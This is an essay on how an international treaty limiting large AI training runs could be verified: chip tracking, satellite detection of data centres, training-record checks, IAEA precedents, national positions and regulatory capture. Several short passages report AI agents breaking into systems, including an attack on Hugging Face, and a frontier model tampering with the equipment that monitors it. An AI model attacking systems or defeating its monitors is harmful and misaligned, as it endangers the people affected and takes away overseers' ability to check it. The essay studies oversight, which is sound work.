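The number of chips needed for a forbidden training run depends on the limit that governments agree. The H100, a widely used Nvidia chip, can do about 10^15 operations a second. If it achieves 40 per cent of that in practice, a developer with about 290 H100s could complete 10^24 operations in 100 days. A run of 10^27 operations in the same time would need about 290,000.

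Proposals for a treaty span that whole range. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight of them, four of which specify a limit. Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10^24 operations and Al Ramiah and colleagues above 10^25. Aguirre would set the limit at 10^27, as would Miotti and colleagues. Inspectors enforcing the strictest limit might be looking for a few shipping containers of equipment, while those enforcing the loosest would be looking for one of the world's larger data centres.

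### What inspectors could observe

Inspectors could follow new chips from the factory because so few companies can make them. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all of the most advanced chips. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns, and three companies make the fast memory the chips need. An agency could register each chip at the factory and require its owner to report where it went.

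Chips already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, which estimates that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips and could trace 15.7 million of them to a company. Some of the other 4.5 million belong to smaller companies that investigators could probably identify. Koopmanschap and Barten think roughly a million would still be unaccounted for, a thousand times as many as the forbidden run in the example needs. Those chips probably belong to many owners, so a million is only a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. Even after identifying a chip's owner, an inspector would still need to find out which building it is in.

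**Data centres and their power supply.** Large data centres use a lot of electricity and need bulky cooling equipment that is visible in satellite images. The table gives data centre size in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips with the same computing power.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment | Can satellites find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | Yes, unless the owner makes a great effort to hide it |
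| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on a small building | Usually, if the owner does not disguise it |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Units like those on a hospital or supermarket | Much less likely |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | Practically no |

The 10 MW limit comes from a single study, in which Joshua Clymer's image classifier found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that intelligence agencies may do better, but they cannot rule out that someone could hide a data centre with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents by disguising it.

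Electricity records would help narrow the search, because a data centre uses a steady amount of power day and night. But so do metal smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. A 2023 estimate that Koopmanschap and Barten cite put the number of data centres above 10 MW at 335 to 1,325 worldwide. An agency as active as the IAEA, which worked at more than 1,300 sites in 2024, could visit all of these in a year, but not the 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW.

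**Training records.** A developer normally records how it trained a model and saves copies of the model during training. Inspectors could pick one stage at random, repeat it with the same data and see whether they got the same result. This would make it harder to disguise a forbidden run as a permitted one. But it would work only on runs that the developer has declared, and the inspectors would need their own chips or supervised use of the developer's.

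Inspectors could calculate a digital fingerprint of a model's weights and later check whether the model in use was the one the developer had declared. They could also test the model, as AISI does. But they could not determine how many copies existed, because a copy is indistinguishable from the original.

### From an inspector's logbook to inspection by machine

Yonadav Shavit's 2023 paper *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* set out one of the first detailed schemes for such inspections. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights it was working on. The developer would keep enough information about each training run to show where the snapshot came from. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check that their snapshots matched declared runs. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could build up a large secret stock.

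Shavit's scheme resembles nuclear accounting. Inspectors would compare the developer's records, which take the place of a plant's books, with the snapshots. If an operator stopped a forbidden program before the inspectors arrived, the chip would still have the snapshot, but inspectors would have to trust the software that took it.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) therefore proposes six layers of verification for rules on large-scale AI, so that less depends on any single device. The layers draw on security features inside chips, separate monitoring devices attached to them, and people such as whistleblowers. If each layer missed half of all violations and the layers failed independently, all six together would miss fewer than 2 per cent (0.5^6 = 0.016). Real failures would often be related, for instance if a government threatened the staff and also tampered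 with the equipment.

Harack and colleagues proposed a similar mixture the same year in *Verification for International AI Governance*. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, the proposal combines resident inspectors, cameras, monitoring devices and "challenge inspections", which inspectors can demand when they suspect a violation. It also includes inspections of chip factories and mathematical proofs of how a developer trained a model. Such a proof could in principle reassure an inspector without revealing the model or its data.

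Much of this technology is not yet usable. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, conclude that the vast majority of the methods they examined need years of research. These include tamper-resistant chip parts that would enforce an agreement's rules, and data centres that rival governments could both trust. Scher and Thiergart still think many agreements could probably be verified even if governments needed them very soon, given enough political will and some cooperation from the inspected countries.

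The two conclusions are compatible because inspectors could start with cruder methods. Satellite images, building permits and company records already help researchers find large data centres. Inspectors could live at these sites, watch the chips through cameras, and measure power use and network traffic. This would cost more and be more intrusive than monitoring built into the chips, but it would not require new chips.

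Koopmanschap and Barten describe how such a system might work in 2026. Every AI chip above the agreed limit would have to be in a monitored data centre, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. They would use cameras, sensors and repeat runs to check the chips' work. If they still could not tell what some chips were doing, they would have the operator switch those chips off and make sure they stayed off. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this technically sufficient to prevent violations at known sites.

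That conclusion depends heavily on the off switch. Turning off a chip when inspectors are unsure how it is being used prevents it from training a forbidden model, but the same chip may be running a bank's fraud checks or a hospital's scanning software. The more often inspectors had to use the switch, the less likely governments would be to accept the system. Better monitoring would matter mainly because it would let lawful work continue. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty objections, any of which might stop an agreement before technical problems did.

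Unlike nuclear material, an AI model could interfere with the equipment used to monitor it. A frontier model may be good at breaking into computer systems, as AISI's tests have shown, so the equipment would have to resist the model as well as its owners. Scher and Thiergart list the new threats from highly capable AI among the main difficulties of verification.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

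AI model weights have no equivalent of nuclear "material unaccounted for". Copying them leaves the original in place, so the accounts still balance, whereas stealing 8 kg of plutonium leaves the store 8 kg short. Digi24's *„Norocul se poate epuiza”*, a Romanian summary of a Foreign Affairs essay, gives this as a main objection to the nuclear comparison. The essay also points out that private companies build most AI and that people can use it for almost anything.

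One reply is to concentrate on the chips. Developers need a large number of them to produce a new frontier model, and even a stolen model needs some to run. A limit on chips would therefore restrict how many copies a thief could use at once. But running one copy takes far fewer chips than training the model did, and one copy may be enough for an attack. Inspectors would have to check the security of the weights before a theft, because they could do little after one, and even less about a model whose weights had been openly released.

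A second difference is that the amount of compute needed to train a dangerous model keeps falling. Researchers regularly find ways to train equally capable models with less computing, whereas better software wouldn't let anyone make a bomb with a hundredth of the plutonium. If, for illustration, the number of chips needed fell by two-thirds every year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years and 3,700 in three. It would then fit in a data centre too small for satellites to find reliably.

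An agency could keep lowering its limit, but each time it would have more companies to inspect and smaller buildings to find. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden data centres to fail first, while tracking new chips and monitoring known data centres would work for longer. They suggest studying whether governments could slow the trend by restricting research that makes training more efficient. That would be drastic, since the same research makes useful AI cheaper. Even without such restrictions, a limit that worked for three years might be worth having if it gave developers time to make their models safer.

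The same AI chips can also do both lawful and forbidden work. This is partly true of nuclear equipment, since centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. But an inspector can take a sample from the plant and measure how enriched the uranium is, whereas a computation leaves nothing to measure afterwards unless someone recorded it.

Some proposals would make chips less suitable for forbidden work. Training a large model requires many chips to exchange data quickly, while answering a customer's question usually takes fewer chips and less communication. An agreement could therefore limit the speed of connections between groups of chips. Manufacturers could also develop chips that run finished models but cannot train new ones. However, researchers are getting better at training models over slow connections. Scher and Thiergart also think it is hard to tell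 what a chip is doing when its operator is trying to disguise it.

Secrecy is a further obstacle, but the IAEA offers a useful precedent. The design of a uranium centrifuge is valuable to its manufacturer and even more valuable to a country that wants a bomb. IAEA inspectors may still enter the centrifuge halls of commercial enrichment plants at short notice, under procedures that protect the design. An AI inspector could likewise check a developer's chips and logs without taking away its weights or training methods. The precedent is imperfect because understanding a training run may require an inspector to see what the developer most wants to hide.

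Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, thinks that verifying a comprehensive AI ban would be "practically impossible" for technical reasons. Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) reports that he cites secrecy, the large number of users and the technology's rapid spread. He is right about a ban on all AI, since no agency could watch every computer. His objection is weaker against a limit on the largest training runs, which need thousands of specialised chips and megawatts of electricity.

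Even a reliable limit on training computation would not show that a model is safe. Eight kilograms of plutonium are dangerous whoever holds them, but 10^26 operations might produce a model that forecasts the weather or one that is skilled at hacking, and an agency would still need testers to tell them apart.

The hidden stock of chips will be easier to deal with if governments start tracking chips early. Once an agency tracks every new chip from the factory, it has to search only for those sold before tracking began, and that number grows every month until it starts. Governments could begin registering chips under their own laws now, before they agree on an international limit or on who should enforce it.

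## Would states accept an international AI agency, and would it be independent?

Governments can register AI chips under their own laws, but international inspectors could enter a data centre only with the host country's permission. The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, rejects any global AI regulator. Even if the United States accepted one, the agency would belong to its member states, so it might be independent of the companies but still depend on the governments it had to check.

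### From a blog post to the Security Council

In *Governance of superintelligence*, a short statement from May 2023, OpenAI's Altman, Brockman and Sutskever proposed an international authority for AI projects above some threshold of ability or compute. It would inspect systems, require audits, test whether developers met safety standards, and limit how widely they could release a model. It would focus on catastrophic risks and leave other questions, such as what a chatbot may say, to each country. Companies could follow the rules voluntarily at first, and individual countries could enforce them later. The statement does not explain what would happen if a powerful country refused to join.

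Two months later Britain chaired the UN Security Council's first meeting on AI. China wanted to keep AI from becoming a "runaway horse", and the United States opposed using it for censorship or repression, according to ThePrint's *UN Security Council holds first meeting to address risks of artificial intelligence*. Russia's deputy ambassador questioned whether the Council was the right place to discuss AI. UN Secretary-General António Guterres created a 39-member advisory body that year, and the General Assembly set up a permanent scientific panel in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings*.

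On 23 September 2026 the Council heard from Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had attacked in July. Altman said that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". Amodei asked for a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, common standards for testing models, better verification, and international reporting of serious accidents, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). These requests cover much of what OpenAI's founders wanted in 2023, but they could be met without an agency with its own inspectors.

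### An inspectorate, a standards body or a certifier

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) compares four kinds of institution. One is a commission of experts that would report on what AI can do and how dangerous it is. Another would spread the benefits of AI to poorer countries, and a third would bring researchers together to work on safety. The fourth, which is closest to the IAEA, would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor whether they did. Ho and colleagues warn that AI may change faster than such a body can write its standards, and that countries may see little reason to join.

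Trager and colleagues (2023) propose a less intrusive agency in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. It would examine each country's AI regulator and certify the country, rather than its companies or models, if its rules and enforcement met an international standard. Members could then refuse to import products that rely on AI from uncertified countries, and refuse to sell those countries AI chips. Similarly, the International Civil Aviation Organization audits national aviation authorities, which inspect the airlines.

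Certification would show foreign inspectors fewer company secrets than direct inspection, and it would let the agency stay small. But certification could only be as good as the national regulators, and a government whose laws looked excellent might still protect a favourite company. The agency would therefore need the right to repeat some of a regulator's checks, as engineers in Gujarat did when they rechecked the auditors' readings.

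The trade penalties would also work only if members could bear the consequences of imposing them. Losing access to chips would badly hurt a small country that refused to join. But if the United States refused, members would have to give up the best American models and could hardly threaten to withhold chips that American companies design. Under present law, the United States could not qualify for a certificate anyway, because it has no regulator of frontier models to certify.

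The *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* would let a core group of countries adopt its first protocol before others, although all countries would eventually have to join. The protocol would create a council of governments for political decisions, a commission for scientific advice, an agency to set standards and monitor how members carried them out, a joint laboratory, and a procedure for settling disputes. NUS's *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* similarly argues for a coalition of willing countries, because waiting for unanimity "would mean paralysis". The Club of Rome's *Urgency of creating governance of Artificial General Intelligence* initially asks for a UN convention but only a feasibility study of an agency.

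A coalition could write standards and share tests quite soon. But it could not assure its members that they were safe from a model trained outside it, and providing that assurance is the main reason to have an inspectorate.

### Where governments stand

President Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2026 that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI. He wants to keep the American lead over China and said the Justice Department would watch the technology closely, according to The Times of Israel's *AI chiefs warn UN Security Council of security risks*. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the Security Council a year earlier that "we totally reject" attempts by international bodies to govern AI centrally (quoted in the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*).

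Kratsios argued to the Council in 2026 that nobody can effectively regulate a technology that people do not yet fully understand, according to 444.hu's *A nagy AI-cégek figyelmeztették a világ vezetői hatalmait* (2026). He wanted each government to build its own expertise and share good practice with others. This is a sound objection to detailed worldwide rules, which could lock early mistakes into a treaty that takes years to amend. It is a weaker objection to inspection or accident reporting, since both would help governments understand the technology.

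At the same meeting, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation, emergency procedures and cross-border cooperation. In July 2025 China had proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, probably to be based in Shanghai. The proposal focused on cooperation and on sharing AI with developing countries. Supporting such a body does not commit China to letting foreigners examine its data centres, and Trump's speech does not rule out every agreement with China.

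The US and China have started to talk about AI risks. Before Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September, their officials had discussed notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to threaten national security. The next day the US announced a channel for such incidents and a continuing dialogue, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could stop one country from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it provides no verification because each side decides what to report.

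The clearest recent Russian doubts come from a scholar who was not announcing Russian policy. Vadim Kozyulin, the foreign ministry academic who considers verification of a complete ban practically impossible, told Lenta.ru that an AI version of the IAEA was unlikely. He also thought that much would depend on the Pentagon, which understands how hard AI is to control.

Support for international rules is wider among countries without leading developers. On 21 September, 22 of them, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control (Aguirre, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*, 2026). France called for an international framework at the Security Council. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, wrote that self-regulation by companies was "nowhere near sufficient" (Global Issues, *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'*,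 2026).

Two people who have run international bodies have also argued for global AI rules. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, was the UN's human rights chief, and Ahmet Üzümcü led the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). In their TIME article *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) argue that countries have governed global dangers before, from nuclear weapons to infectious diseases, and must now do so for AI. Robinson had earlier called for binding, globally agreed rules as chair of The Elders, a group of former leaders. By November 2026 she also wanted to pause AI development, according to The Journal's *Mary Robinson says AI has 'gone far enough'*.

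The OPCW is a useful precedent because its inspectors regularly visit private chemical plants. A treaty between governments can therefore reach companies, provided that each government passes laws requiring its companies to admit inspectors. Accordingly, LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, a podcast on nuclear policy, think that governing AI at home is more urgent, and harder, than building international frameworks. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning research group, is far more alarmed about AI than Kratsios, but he too mostly calls for national action, including licences that developers would need before building a system and again before releasing it.

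### Burnham's Manchester Compact

Britain wants the G20 to agree on a "Manchester Compact" while Britain holds the presidency in 2027. It would rest on four principles that Andy Burnham set out to MPs on 30 November 2026, including independent checks on developers. Downing Street announced on 1 December that AISI would publish proposed international standards before the G20's next meeting, in Miami, and that Britain would offer the institute's expertise to other countries. The leaders' summit in Manchester is due in November 2027, according to The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*.

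One advantage of the G20 over a coalition of the willing is that the United States, China and Russia all belong to it. Their membership is also the reason to expect a weak text, because the G20 works by consensus and its declarations are not binding. Burnham's principle of independent checks does not specify who the experts are, who pays them or whether a developer may refuse them access. Whether the compact leads to oversight depends on those details.

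The Week collects press comment on Burnham's chances. Robert Booth of The Guardian expects him to present Britain as a go-between, like Harold Macmillan between Kennedy and Khrushchev. Tom Ough of UnHerd thinks Britain would gain leverage by using open-weight models and building many more data centres. Sharing AISI's skills with countries that have no testers of their own could achieve something sooner. But AISI can't give them access to models, and after the White House's request in September it briefly lacked access to some itself.

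### Why each side fears that the other would cheat

Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, compares the United States and China to players in a "prisoner's dilemma". Both would be safer if both slowed down, but each fears that the other would continue in secret.

Some invented scores show how inspectors could help. Suppose two countries get 3 points each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country then does better by racing, whether its rival holds back (4 instead of 3) or races (1 instead of 0), so both race and get 1 each.

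Suppose inspectors have a chance p of catching a cheat early enough for the rival to start racing again. A cheat who is caught gets only 1, so cheating is worth 4(1 − p) + 1p on average, or 4 − 3p. This is less than the 3 for holding back if p is greater than one third, so inspectors could deter cheating even if they caught fewer than half of cheats in time.

That changes if a secret lead is worth far more. Kluth quotes Trump as saying that "whoever wins AI wins". If a successful cheat got 31 instead of 4, cheating would be worth 31 − 30p, and inspectors would need more than a 93 per cent chance of catching the cheat. A government that expects the winner to dominate the world will demand nearly perfect inspections before it agrees, and current methods cannot provide them for hidden data centres.

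Kluth thinks that the game of "Chicken", in which two drivers race towards each other, may be a better comparison. If racing together means disaster, say a score of −10 for both, a country does better by holding back even if its rival races. Much of the disagreement about an agency therefore depends on how dangerous governments think uncontrolled AI is. If both countries thought it was likely to kill their own people, they could accept imperfect inspections. Trump's speech suggests that he thinks falling behind is the bigger risk.

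### Who runs the IAEA

The IAEA is well protected from the nuclear industry's influence. Companies have no seats on its board and do not pay for its inspections, and its statute forbids staff to take instructions from any government or other outside body. Its independence from powerful states is less clear.

The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 members. The General Conference, in which every member state has a vote, elects 22. The outgoing board chooses the other 13, mainly from the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, so the great powers are always represented. The board appoints the director general for four years, with the General Conference's approval. The board makes most decisions by simple majority and no country has a veto, so it is harder to block than the Security Council.

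Member states also fund the IAEA. The United States' share is about a quarter of the regular budget, so a late American payment can disrupt the agency's work. A government displeased with an inspection can punish the agency by paying late, which no company can do.

The five recognised nuclear-weapon states accept inspections only voluntarily. They choose which civilian plants to offer, and the IAEA visits only some of those. This arrangement makes sense if the aim is to prevent more countries from getting nuclear weapons. It would not work for AI, because the United States and China, where the most capable models are, would be exempt from mandatory inspections.

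When the IAEA finds a breach, it can withhold technical help or suspend a country's rights as a member. Otherwise it has to report the country to the Security Council, which can impose sanctions or authorise force. Any of the five permanent members, which are also the five nuclear-weapon states, can veto that. The Stimson Center doubts that the Council is suited to AI, since its permanent membership dates from 1945 and diplomats agree far more slowly than the technology changes. The veto is a more serious problem, because the United States or China could use it to block any Council penalty against itself or a close ally.

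### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Iraq joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material it declared. In practice, they went only where Iraq had declared such material, and they did not find its weapons programme, part of which was in other buildings on a site they visited. After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also began a crash programme to make a bomb from uranium in its inspected reactor fuel, hoping to finish before the agency could react.

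Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War stopped the work. In April 1991 the Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere in Iraq. That June, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots when a team photographed trucks carrying enrichment equipment, but the inspectors got their pictures. The agency had the same profession and many of the same skills as before the war, but it gained this access only because Iraq had been defeated. An AI inspectorate that could visit only declared data centres would likewise be unable to see what was happening at undeclared ones.

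A state can refuse access even after inspectors find evidence that its declaration was false, as North Korea did. After its inspection agreement took effect in 1992, North Korea declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium. IAEA laboratories analysed samples from the site and found that it must have separated plutonium more often than it claimed. The agency asked to inspect two suspected waste stores, partly because of American satellite pictures. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

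The board reported the case to the Security Council within weeks. The Council called on North Korea to cooperate but imposed no sanctions. The United States achieved more in 1994, when it promised fuel and reactors in an agreement that froze the plutonium programme for about eight years. When the agreement collapsed, North Korea expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it left the treaty. It tested a bomb in October 2006. The inspectors had caught the false declaration 13 years earlier, but nobody with the power to stop the programme had managed to stop it.

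The IAEA had unusually good access in Iran for a time. Under a 2015 agreement with six powers and the European Union, Iran limited its enrichment and accepted closer monitoring. The United States left the agreement in 2018, after a change of president, and from 2021 Iran stopped applying the extra inspection rules. Much of the inspectors' access had depended on that political agreement.

On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in breach of its obligations, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Russia and China voted against. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June. Iran then suspended cooperation with the agency and accused it of preparing the way for the attacks.

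The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 441 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent just before the war. That contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the agency's "significant quantity" of 25 kg. After the strikes, inspectors could no longer confirm where the uranium was. UN sanctions returned in September 2025 despite Russian and Chinese objections, and in February 2026 a new war stopped all of the agency's field work in Iran.

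Iran's case shows that enforcing limits by bombing can damage equipment but can also end the inspections that show what is left. It may also make other governments reluctant to give inspectors precise information about valuable sites. A country asked to declare the location and security of its largest data centres would have the same worry, especially if the agency received intelligence from a rival.

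### How much credit the inspectors deserve

A 2026 essay in Foreign Affairs argues that people who want to copy nuclear controls overestimate what those controls achieved. In 1963 President Kennedy expected 15 to 25 nuclear powers within a decade, and today there are nine. The essay attributes much of that restraint to pressure from the superpowers, the cost of the weapons and changes inside countries, according to Minval Politika's Russian translation. American threats and promises of protection persuaded South Korea and Taiwan to stop developing nuclear weapons. Sweden and Switzerland gave up their efforts largely because of the expense, and Argentina and Brazil did so after becoming democracies. South Africa built six warheads and then dismantled them as apartheid ended.

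India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite the inspection system. The essay treats this as evidence that the system could do little against a determined government. That is fair for North Korea, but the other three never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they show the danger of leaving countries out more than a failure of inspection.

The essay adds that AI has not had a shock comparable to Hiroshima, which turned fear into political action. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 alarmed officials but did no large-scale damage, and the essay argues that they are unlikely to create enough lasting pressure to build a strong agency. According to Digi24's summary, the essay also warns that the world must not wait for such a shock.

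According to War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, another difference is that governments built nuclear weapons and decide whether to use them, while the head of an AI company can release a model to millions of people. The article describes nothing comparable to such a release in the nuclear world, but it draws one useful parallel with an American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons, which also puts an enormous decision in one person's hands.

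The IAEA's history suggests that inspectors are most useful when powerful countries already agree on what they want to prevent. The Soviet Union opposed the agency's inspections at first, but from about 1963 it joined the United States in supporting them, because both wanted to keep the number of nuclear powers small. The United States and China may share an interest in keeping AI from helping terrorists make biological weapons. It is much less certain that they would accept limits on their own most advanced models.

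### What exists now

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals rather than government representatives. The secretary-general recommends them and the General Assembly appoints them. The United States voted against the list of members in February 2026. The panel reviews research on civilian AI and reports its conclusions, but does not tell governments what to do. Its co-chair, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told the Security Council in September that no country could contain the threat alone. Two days earlier, the panel had warned that existing protections were "unravelling", citing the Hugging Face attack.

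National testing bodies work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes. Its ten founding members included Britain, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Kenya, but not China. Members have tested models jointly, partly to find out why two teams can get different results from the same model.

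| Task of oversight | UN scientific panel | Network of institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring risk | Reviews existing research | Members test models and compare their methods |
| Setting standards | Gives advice only | Works on common ways to measure, not on how much risk is acceptable |
| Permitting or stopping a model | No power | No power |
| Verifying compliance | No inspectors | No right to check developers or countries |
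| Investigating incidents | Can comment on what others publish | No joint investigators |

The panel is more independent than the network, because no government can recall a member for an awkward finding. The network knows more about the models, because some of its members test them before release. An agency could combine these strengths by having scientists choose the questions and the national institutes supply testers. But the two bodies combined would still leave three of the five tasks undone, including the verification that the IAEA exists to do.

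### What an AI agency would need

The treaty would have to give inspectors a right of access that covers undeclared sites, because Iraq and North Korea both concealed nuclear work from the IAEA. This right would have to apply equally to all members, including the United States and China, and to models that companies use only internally. Countries will insist on some protection for military secrets, but a general exemption for military AI would let a government hide a forbidden project by moving it to a defence laboratory.

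The agency would have to pay well above the usual salaries at international organisations to hire people who can test frontier models. Member states might also lend it specialists from their national institutes, as long as inspectors did not examine companies from their own country. The IAEA's experience suggests that contributions should be compulsory and paid a year or more in advance. A cap on any one country's share would make it harder to leave the agency short of money after an unwelcome report.

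The agency's director should serve a single fixed term, so that they have no reason to be cautious in the hope of reappointment. The board could decide by majority vote, as the IAEA's does, and include countries without a large AI industry. The United States and China would probably need permanent seats, but they should not control which sites inspectors visit or what the inspectors conclude.

An agency could publish its general findings while withholding weapons information and trade secrets. A country accused of a breach should be able to reply publicly but not to stop publication. Like AISI, the agency would need an outside inspector to check its computer security and investigate its own accidents.

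The power to act would be the hardest condition for an AI agency to meet. To avoid relying on the Security Council, the treaty itself could set penalties, so that a confirmed breach would automatically suspend a country's purchases of AI chips unless a large majority of members voted to stop the suspension. This could work against most countries, but it would work against the United States or China only if the other led the response and accepted the economic damage.

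The two countries also have most of the computing power the agency would inspect. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75 per cent of the performance of known AI supercomputers and China had 15 per cent, although its survey covered only part of the world's stock. An agreement between them would cover most of the largest training runs even if no other country signed. If the United States stayed out, inspectors would miss most of the leading developers. Few American politicians would accept limits at home unless China joined too.

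The United States and China might decide they do not need an international agency to check on each other. Under their 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union sent their own inspectors to each other's sites. A similar arrangement for AI could start with fewer members and no new bureaucracy, but other countries would have to rely on what the two rivals chose to tell them.

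## Should the overseers come from outside Silicon Valley?

Most people who know how to build frontier models learned it at the companies an overseer would check, and they may still have friends, shares or job prospects there. An overseer could hire people without such ties, who are easier to trust but may not know what to look for. Rules can do a good deal about money and jobs, but less about friendships and shared beliefs. Moving the overseer to another country does little about any of these.

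### Five kinds of outsider

An overseer can be an outsider in at least five ways. It may take no money from developers. Its staff may never have worked for a developer and not hope to. They may have different friends and beliefs from people in the industry. The overseer may be in another country, or it may answer to the people who would suffer if a model caused a disaster. A London engineer who owns a million dollars of Anthropic shares lives far from Silicon Valley but has a strong financial reason to want the company to do well. A retired nuclear inspector in San Francisco may be an outsider in every way except location.

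AI developers don't pay METR, but it is close to them in other ways. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some developers' staff. Some people on one of its projects had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. METR also acknowledged that its access to unreleased models and free computing power gives it a reason to stay on good terms with developers.

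The UN's scientific panel on AI is much further from the industry, but it also has to be independent of governments. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, treat independence from industry and independence from states as separate problems. They complain that the panel's report named its funders but not the amounts or conditions, and did not declare its members' individual interests, though they don't regard these omissions as evidence of capture. They also point out that the panel criticises developers for assessing themselves, yet relies heavily on developers' evidence for its own claims about what AI can do.

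| | AISI | METR | UN scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' money | None | No payment for risk assessments, but free use of models | No developer among its named funders |
| Careers in the industry | Some senior staff came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind | Some staff came from developers | Members' interests not declared in its July 2026 report |
| Friends and outlook | Probably some overlap | Shared premises and some close relationships | Varied, but uses developers' evidence |
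| Country | Britain | United States | Members from many countries |
| Answers to | British ministers | Its own board | UN member states, which appoint it |

None of the three answers to everyone at risk. An epidemic that began with an American model could kill people in Kenya, who cannot vote out the British ministers in charge of AISI and have no say in who runs METR. The Commons committee's plan to let ministers decide how much risk is acceptable would give some control to British voters but to nobody else.

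Distance from California is the least useful of the five. It did not stop Anthropic from hiring Rishi Sunak and Matt Clifford or protect AISI from the White House's request in September.

### How an industry wins over its regulator

The economist George Stigler gave the classic account of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries generally get the regulation they want, because a rule can be worth a fortune to a few companies while costing each member of the public very little. Suppose a weak safety rule saves five developers $10 billion and exposes 300 million people to a risk that each would pay $40 to avoid. The public loses $12 billion, more than the companies gain. But each company has $2 billion at stake and can afford lobbyists, while hardly anyone will write to a politician about $40.

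AI companies also have an advantage over officials because they know much more about their products. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper, lists this as one reason regulatory capture is more likely in fast-moving industries where a few companies hold most of the resources. Officials who know they lack expertise look for help, and much of it comes from the companies they are supposed to regulate.

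Other industries may also try to influence an AI regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) mentions schools, hospitals, lawyers and media companies, whose interests AI could threaten. An official with no links to AI companies might still have links to people who would like AI to fail. According to the paper, technology companies probably do little lobbying for rules that would shut out their rivals. Microsoft and Altman have, however, argued for AI licences.

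An industry can capture its regulators without bribing them or offering them jobs. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2014), the law professor James Kwak argued that before the 2008 crash, American financial regulators had come to see the world as bankers did. Regulators may side with people they see as their own kind, defer to people of higher status, and trust people they know, and a rule against owning shares would not prevent any of this.

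Sharing AI developers' outlook can make testers more worried as well as more lenient. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic quoted by Common Dreams, puts the chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade at more than 10 per cent. A tester who agrees with him is unlikely to approve a dangerous model out of friendship. But that tester might neglect less dramatic harms, such as unfair loan decisions, or accept the common argument that careful companies should build powerful AI before careless ones do.

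For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how the industry gains influence. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, in which companies help decide which problems politicians discuss. Thirteen mentioned lobbying and other advocacy, ten mentioned influence over academic research, and seven mentioned the companies' high status. The interviews record experts' concerns and don't measure how often companies succeed. Still, they suggest that checking officials for conflicts of interest would miss much of this influence, because an official with no ties to a company may be working on problems the company helped put on the agenda.

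### Staff who leave for the industry

Job moves are easier to count than shared beliefs. Bien and Prasad (2016), writing in the medical journal BMJ, traced 55 FDA staff who had reviewed drugs for cancer and blood disorders between 2001 and 2010. Of the 26 who had left the agency, 15 later worked for or advised drug companies. The study did not compare the decisions of reviewers who left and reviewers who stayed, so it cannot show whether the hope of a job made anyone more lenient. Drug companies are also the obvious employers for people who understand cancer trials.

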